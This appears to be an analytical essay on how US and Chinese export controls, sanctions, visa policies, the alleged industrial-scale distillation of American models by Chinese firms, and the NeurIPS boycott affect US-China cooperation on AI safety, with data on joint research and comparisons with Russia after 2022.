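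A more direct obstacle is the Entity List, a US government list of foreign organisations that cannot receive controlled American goods, software or technology without a licence. In early 2025 Washington added Zhipu AI and the Beijing Academy of AI, citing China's military modernisation. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among those that first made safety commitments at Seoul. The Beijing Academy belongs to the association that serves as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. The listings therefore make joint work harder with some of the Chinese organisations that have shown the most interest in it.

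### China's restrictions

China's best-known restrictions are on raw materials. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven rare-earth elements, which manufacturers use in strong magnets for electric motors, aircraft and weapons. IANS's *Chip curbs, mineral supplies test Trump’s China diplomacy ahead of Xi talks* (2026) cites an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. The analysis found that American imports of the restricted compounds and metals from China averaged 19.3 tonnes a month between November 2025 and September 2026, about 75 percent less than before.

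The United States and China have each used trade restrictions to respond to the other's. At the end of September 2025, the United States extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones. Ten days later, China announced much wider controls on rare earths. Both governments suspended their new rules after Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, that October. The American suspension runs from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026, according to the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal.

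China also suspended a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but only until 27 November 2026. Washington released its data centre rule eleven days before that date, so Beijing could have retaliated by letting the suspension expire. Stan describes an unwritten bargain in which Washington refrains from new technology restrictions and China keeps supplying critical minerals, and each government thinks the other has fallen short.

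China restricts the movement of people as well as goods. The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers* mentions reports that China stopped two executives of Manus, a Chinese-founded maker of AI agents, from leaving the country while regulators reviewed its sale to the American company Meta. Chinese specialists who see colleagues lose the right to travel may become more careful about their own foreign contacts.

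### The distillation dispute

On 8 September 2026, twelve days before Bessent and He Lifeng discussed AI in New York, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), they said the companies had extracted billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly reached the models through intermediaries that hid who was asking and through shared subscriptions bought in bulk. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' strategy and thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

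The agencies accepted that distillation is a legitimate research technique. They objected to the scale, the concealment and the breach of American companies' terms of use.

The account of DeepSeek's alleged distillation is detailed, but some of its dates are wrong. It lists 12 American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but at least three of them, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek could have used those models later, so the error does not disprove the accusation, but it gives officials in Beijing an easy reason to doubt the rest.

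China rejected the accusation the next day. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) quotes Mao Ning of the Foreign Ministry, who attributed China's progress in AI to "technological self-reliance". The Commerce Ministry came closer to justifying distillation than denying it. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the ministry called the claims groundless, but also described distillation as a common and neutral technique and said that some American companies had distilled Chinese models. The two governments seem to disagree less about whether Chinese companies learn from American models than about whether they do anything wrong.

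Each side can treat the affair as evidence of the other's bad faith. If the accusation is true, Chinese companies exploited access to American models with their government's knowledge, which fits Kydd's definition of an untrustworthy partner. An American official could conclude that Chinese scientists would exploit shared safety methods too. Chinese officials see the United States, which already restricts their access to chips, trying to restrict a common technique as well. China's Commerce Ministry called this a pursuit of "technological hegemony" and a "computing power monopoly".

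Both conclusions go further than the evidence. Chinese companies that are short of chips have a commercial reason to distill American models, whatever their government thinks about AI accidents. Washington would object to distillation even if it badly wanted safety talks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Beijing thinks Washington is equally likely to be sincere or insincere about safety. Beijing also expects Washington to accuse Chinese companies of distillation 90 percent of the time if it is insincere and 80 percent of the time if it is sincere. An accusation should then raise Beijing's estimate that Washington is insincere only from 50 to 53 percent.

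Other evidence suggests that Chinese officials distrust the motives behind talk of AI danger. Chinese negotiators spent much of the 2024 Geneva meeting complaining about export controls, and Stan reports that Beijing called an AI industry proposal to slow down "fearmongering". Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* notes that a 2025 Chinese policy describes AI as "a powerful engine of economic development". A government that sees AI this way will view limits on chips as an attack on its growth, even if American officials are concerned about weapons.

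It is hard to know how sincerely Chinese officials hold these suspicions, because voicing them is also useful in negotiations. In its statement on distillation, the Commerce Ministry threatened "resolute countermeasures" but also said China was willing to hold constructive talks on AI. Suspicion of American motives evidently did not keep Beijing away from the talks, though it may have made Chinese officials more reluctant to reveal anything in them.

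The dispute could also make safety tests less reliable. The American agencies advised developers to look for unusual patterns of prompts and to "subtly alter" their models' answers to suspected distillers. Safety researchers also send models thousands of unusual prompts, so a Chinese institute that tested an American model without the developer's agreement might receive altered answers and have no way of knowing.

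### Avoiding contact that is legal

In November 2018 the US Department of Justice launched the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage that also led to charges against university researchers, often for failing to disclose Chinese connections. Several cases collapsed. Prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in 2021 and dropped the case a year later. Chen then moved from semiconductor research to fluid dynamics. The department ended the programme in February 2022.

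Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, studied scientists and engineers in the United States who had written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues between 2009 and 2013. They matched 6,926 of these researchers with 13,685 similar ones whose foreign co-authors all came from other countries. The two groups did not differ significantly before 2019.

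| After 2019 | Past co-authors in China | Co-authors in other countries only |
|---|---|---|
| Annual US federal funding | 17.5% lower than the comparison group | – |
| Still publishing at the end of 2021 | 92% | 95% |
| People of Asian descent among those who stopped publishing | 64% | 26% |

Researchers with Chinese partners were also more likely to change subjects. People of Asian descent made up 56 percent of that group, so they were somewhat overrepresented among those who stopped publishing.

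The comparison cannot show why the researchers lost funding. Agencies may have rejected more of their applications, or the researchers may have submitted fewer. Li and colleagues mention earlier survey evidence that senior scientists had become less likely to apply for federal grants, which suggests a drop in applications explains part of the loss. The pandemic may also explain some of it, since China kept its borders closed longer than most countries. But the researchers' move to new subjects began in 2019, before the pandemic.

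Interviews show avoidance more directly. In The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026), Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University, said that people worry about "whether they should even give a talk at Chinese universities". A professor at an American public university was careful about contact with Chinese colleagues even though all of the professor's research is public, and said that "everyone tends to overreact in order to be on the safe side". A few interviews cannot show how common such caution is, but they make the drop in funding easier to understand.

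Visa restrictions bar some students and researchers and worry others, who may expect a refusal or trouble at the border. In May 2020 President Trump barred graduate students and researchers connected to Chinese organisations that the US government linked to military technology. *Changes in co-publication patterns* (2022) found that fewer authors held positions in both China and the United States, and concluded that political tension had probably damaged American cooperation with China more than the pandemic had. It attributed part of the change to fewer Chinese people seeking visas and fewer places for them in the United States.

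American science would lose a lot if Chinese students stayed away. *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022) calculates that students from China on temporary visas received 17 percent of all American doctorates in science and engineering in 2020, and that about 87 percent of Chinese graduates have stayed in the United States. Some of these graduates could explain Chinese research to American testers and tell them whom to ask in Beijing.

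### The NeurIPS dispute

In March 2026 an error by the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the most important annual conferences on machine learning, led to a boycott by a major Chinese scientific body. Chinese researchers are among the conference's largest contributors. On 23 March the organisers published a handbook that appeared to bar papers from any institution on a broad set of American sanctions lists, which include large Chinese companies such as Huawei.

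American law did not require this. In its apology, NeurIPS (2026) said it had linked to a government search tool covering far more restrictions than the conference had to follow, and blamed poor communication between its foundation and its lawyers. It corrected the handbook on 27 March. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* describes a similar case in 2004, when the US Treasury reversed a ruling that would have made journals seek permission to edit papers from embargoed countries.

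On the day NeurIPS corrected its handbook, the China Association for Science and Technology, the country's largest federation of scientists, stopped funding travel to the conference. In its *Statement* (2026), the association also announced that papers accepted there would no longer count as representative achievements in applications to its own projects. Tang (2026) reports in *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* that the association accused the organisers of bringing "political hegemony" into academic exchanges.

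The association kept its boycott after the apology. According to The Wire China, one Chinese scientist said many colleagues had decided not to submit papers because it might look "politically incorrect" and harm their careers. Chinese scientific bodies also approached the organisers of domestic conferences about making the events more competitive.

All three kinds of obstacle contributed to the NeurIPS dispute. A narrow set of sanctions applied, the organisers excluded more people than the law required, and Chinese officials treated the exclusion as evidence of American intentions. Chinese researchers then avoided contact that their government had not forbidden. None of this involved AI safety, but NeurIPS is one of the places where Chinese and American safety researchers meet without an invitation from either government.

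### How much joint research has declined

Studies of joint publications seem to contradict each other because they measure different things. The simplest measure, the number of papers with authors in both the United States and China, has not collapsed. Knight, in *An analysis of 5,290 AI research papers at NeurIPS*, used an AI coding tool to examine the papers accepted in 2025 and found 141 collaborations between American and Chinese laboratories, up from 134 among 4,497 papers a year earlier, though the share fell from 3.0 to 2.7 percent. The Emerging Technology Observatory, which tracks AI research, found that joint AI papers rose by 3 percent and that each country was still the other's most frequent partner.

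Other studies have found a decline. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney told The Wire China that joint AI research peaked in 2019, a finding based on 1.4 million publications from the past 25 years. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) links a fall in the international share of machine-learning papers between 2020 and 2024 to less cooperation between the two countries.

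When a country writes more papers on its own, the proportion with foreign co-authors can fall even if it loses no partners. *The Securitization of Science* (2026) found that this proportion fell for China in all 20 fields it examined between 2018 and 2022, and it attributes most of the decline to China's growing domestic output. The differences between fields support this explanation. The proportion fell by 17.3 percentage points in psychology but only 2.7 in engineering, where fear of espionage cases should have had a greater effect.

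The most careful measure compares actual cooperation with the amount expected from each country's size. Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, analysed almost two million AI papers from 1990 to 2021. Raw counts can understate how close a tie is. In 2021 French researchers wrote 198 papers with Italian colleagues and 52 with Tunisian ones, but these made up 5 percent of Italy's international work and 15 percent of Tunisia's. Gallo and colleagues therefore built randomised networks that kept each country's total roughly the same, then looked for pairs of countries that cooperated more or less than in the random versions.

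By this measure, American and Chinese researchers cooperate less than expected, and the gap has widened since 2000 even though they published more joint papers. Britain and Germany have grown closer to the United States and further from China, while India, Singapore and South Korea have done the reverse. France, Canada and Japan have grown closer to both.

Neither the China Initiative nor the chip controls can be the whole cause of the gap, which began to widen long before either. The data end in 2021, before the first chip controls, so they cannot show the controls' effects. Political tension has probably slowed the growth of joint AI research and changed who takes part, but the evidence does not show that it has ended such research. Little of this research is about safety, and a small number of scientists could keep up a useful exchange on safety even if cooperation declined in other areas.

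### Russia after 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine damaged scientific ties far more than American and Chinese trade restrictions have. The clearest example is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, which had worked with Soviet physicists since the 1960s despite the Cold War. In March 2022 its member states suspended Russia's observer status and stopped new projects with Russian institutions. They let the cooperation agreement with Russia expire on 30 November 2024, which ended the participation of about 500 scientists from Russian institutes.

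The war also divided scientists. For about a year, the large research teams at CERN delayed publishing their papers in journals because some members refused to be listed beside colleagues from Russian institutions. The teams eventually agreed to list these colleagues without naming their institutes.

CERN's member states broke with Russia to condemn its invasion of Ukraine. Distrust explains the break less well, because CERN does no military research and publishes its results, so Russia could not have exploited much. The member states still let Russian physicists employed outside Russia stay, and CERN kept its agreement with an international research institute near Moscow. Ukraine made a milder protest of the same kind when it abstained from the vote on the UN's AI panel because the panel had a Russian member.

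Some cooperation with Russia survived because both sides needed it. American and Russian crews continued to run the International Space Station, which neither country could easily operate alone. In February 2023, Russia suspended its participation in the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, but said it would still give notice of missile launches under a 1988 agreement. Both governments benefit from those notices, because a mistaken alarm could start a nuclear war.

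A war over Taiwan would probably end most joint AI research between China and the West, as Russia's invasion of Ukraine ended most of its cooperation with CERN. A channel for reporting AI incidents might survive, as the missile launch notices between Russia and the United States did, especially if officials had used it for some years before the war.

### The Iran war

The American and Israeli war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, seems to have delayed the AI talks without stopping them. Trump had planned to visit Beijing in April but went in mid-May, and the war is the most likely reason. China had grounds to object, because it buys most of Iran's oil exports. ABC News reported American strikes on oil tankers in early September, yet Bessent and He held the AI dialogue two weeks later.

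Neither government appears to have made the dialogue conditional on events in Iran. This is only weak evidence that talks on AI can withstand a war, because American and Chinese forces were not fighting each other and both presidents wanted to preserve their trade truce.

### Do export controls help or harm cooperation?

Critics argue that export controls destroy the trust that cooperation needs. If Chinese leaders believe the United States wants to keep China weak, they will doubt American warnings about AI and look for hidden motives in American proposals. Controls also encourage China to build its own chips, models and conferences, which makes it harder for scientists to compare results.

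Supporters reply that export controls give the United States time and bargaining power. A country with a secure lead can test its models more carefully, and it loses less if a rival exploits its openness. It also has something to offer in exchange for restraint. In the assurance game, controls could reduce how much trust Washington needs before it cooperates.

Beijing has to cooperate too, and chip controls that make Washington feel safer may make Beijing feel that it cannot slow down. Players who fell behind in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment tended to take more risks, although the evidence for that was weak. If governments respond in the same way, chip controls would mean that Washington needs less trust to cooperate but Beijing needs more.

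In 2026 restrictions and talks grew together.

| Month | Trade and technology | AI talks |
|---|---|---|
| January | Washington allows some H200 sales | None |
| May | Washington repeats that Chinese-owned companies abroad need licences | Trump and Xi discuss AI safety in Beijing |
| September | American agencies accuse six Chinese companies of distillation | First dialogue since 2024; agreement to set up an incident channel |
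| November | Washington restricts foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies | Bessent offers to exchange test methods; the leaders meet in Shenzhen |

This contradicts the critics' strongest claim, that restrictions make talks impossible. A weaker version, that governments still talk but reveal little, fits the events of 2026 well. China's short summary of the Shenzhen meeting, which appeared days after the data centre rule, did not mention testing or the incident channel. But China had said little about testing before the rule either.

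There is little evidence that the controls gave Washington bargaining power over AI safety. Stan reports that, according to the US trade representative, the two sides did not discuss chip controls in Beijing in May. The permission to buy H200s won no visible concession on safety, and China blocked the chips. Supporters of the controls also disagree about their purpose. IANS cites a New York Times report that advocates of a tougher policy feared Trump would trade the November restrictions away. Washington cannot trade controls for concessions if their supporters refuse to give them up, but the controls could still give American developers more time. Whether that time improves safety depends on how the developers use it, which the record of the talks does not show.

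Restrictions and talks may also have grown together because both were responses to rapid progress in AI. As models became more capable, both governments had more reason to fear an accident, and Washington had more reason to limit China's access to chips. If so, each might have gone ahead at much the same pace without the other.

The next few months should provide a better test, because the 90-day period for existing data centres ends in mid-February 2027. If Washington enforces the rule and the two governments still name contact points and agree on which incidents to report, critics of the controls will find it much harder to argue that restrictions prevent cooperation on safety.
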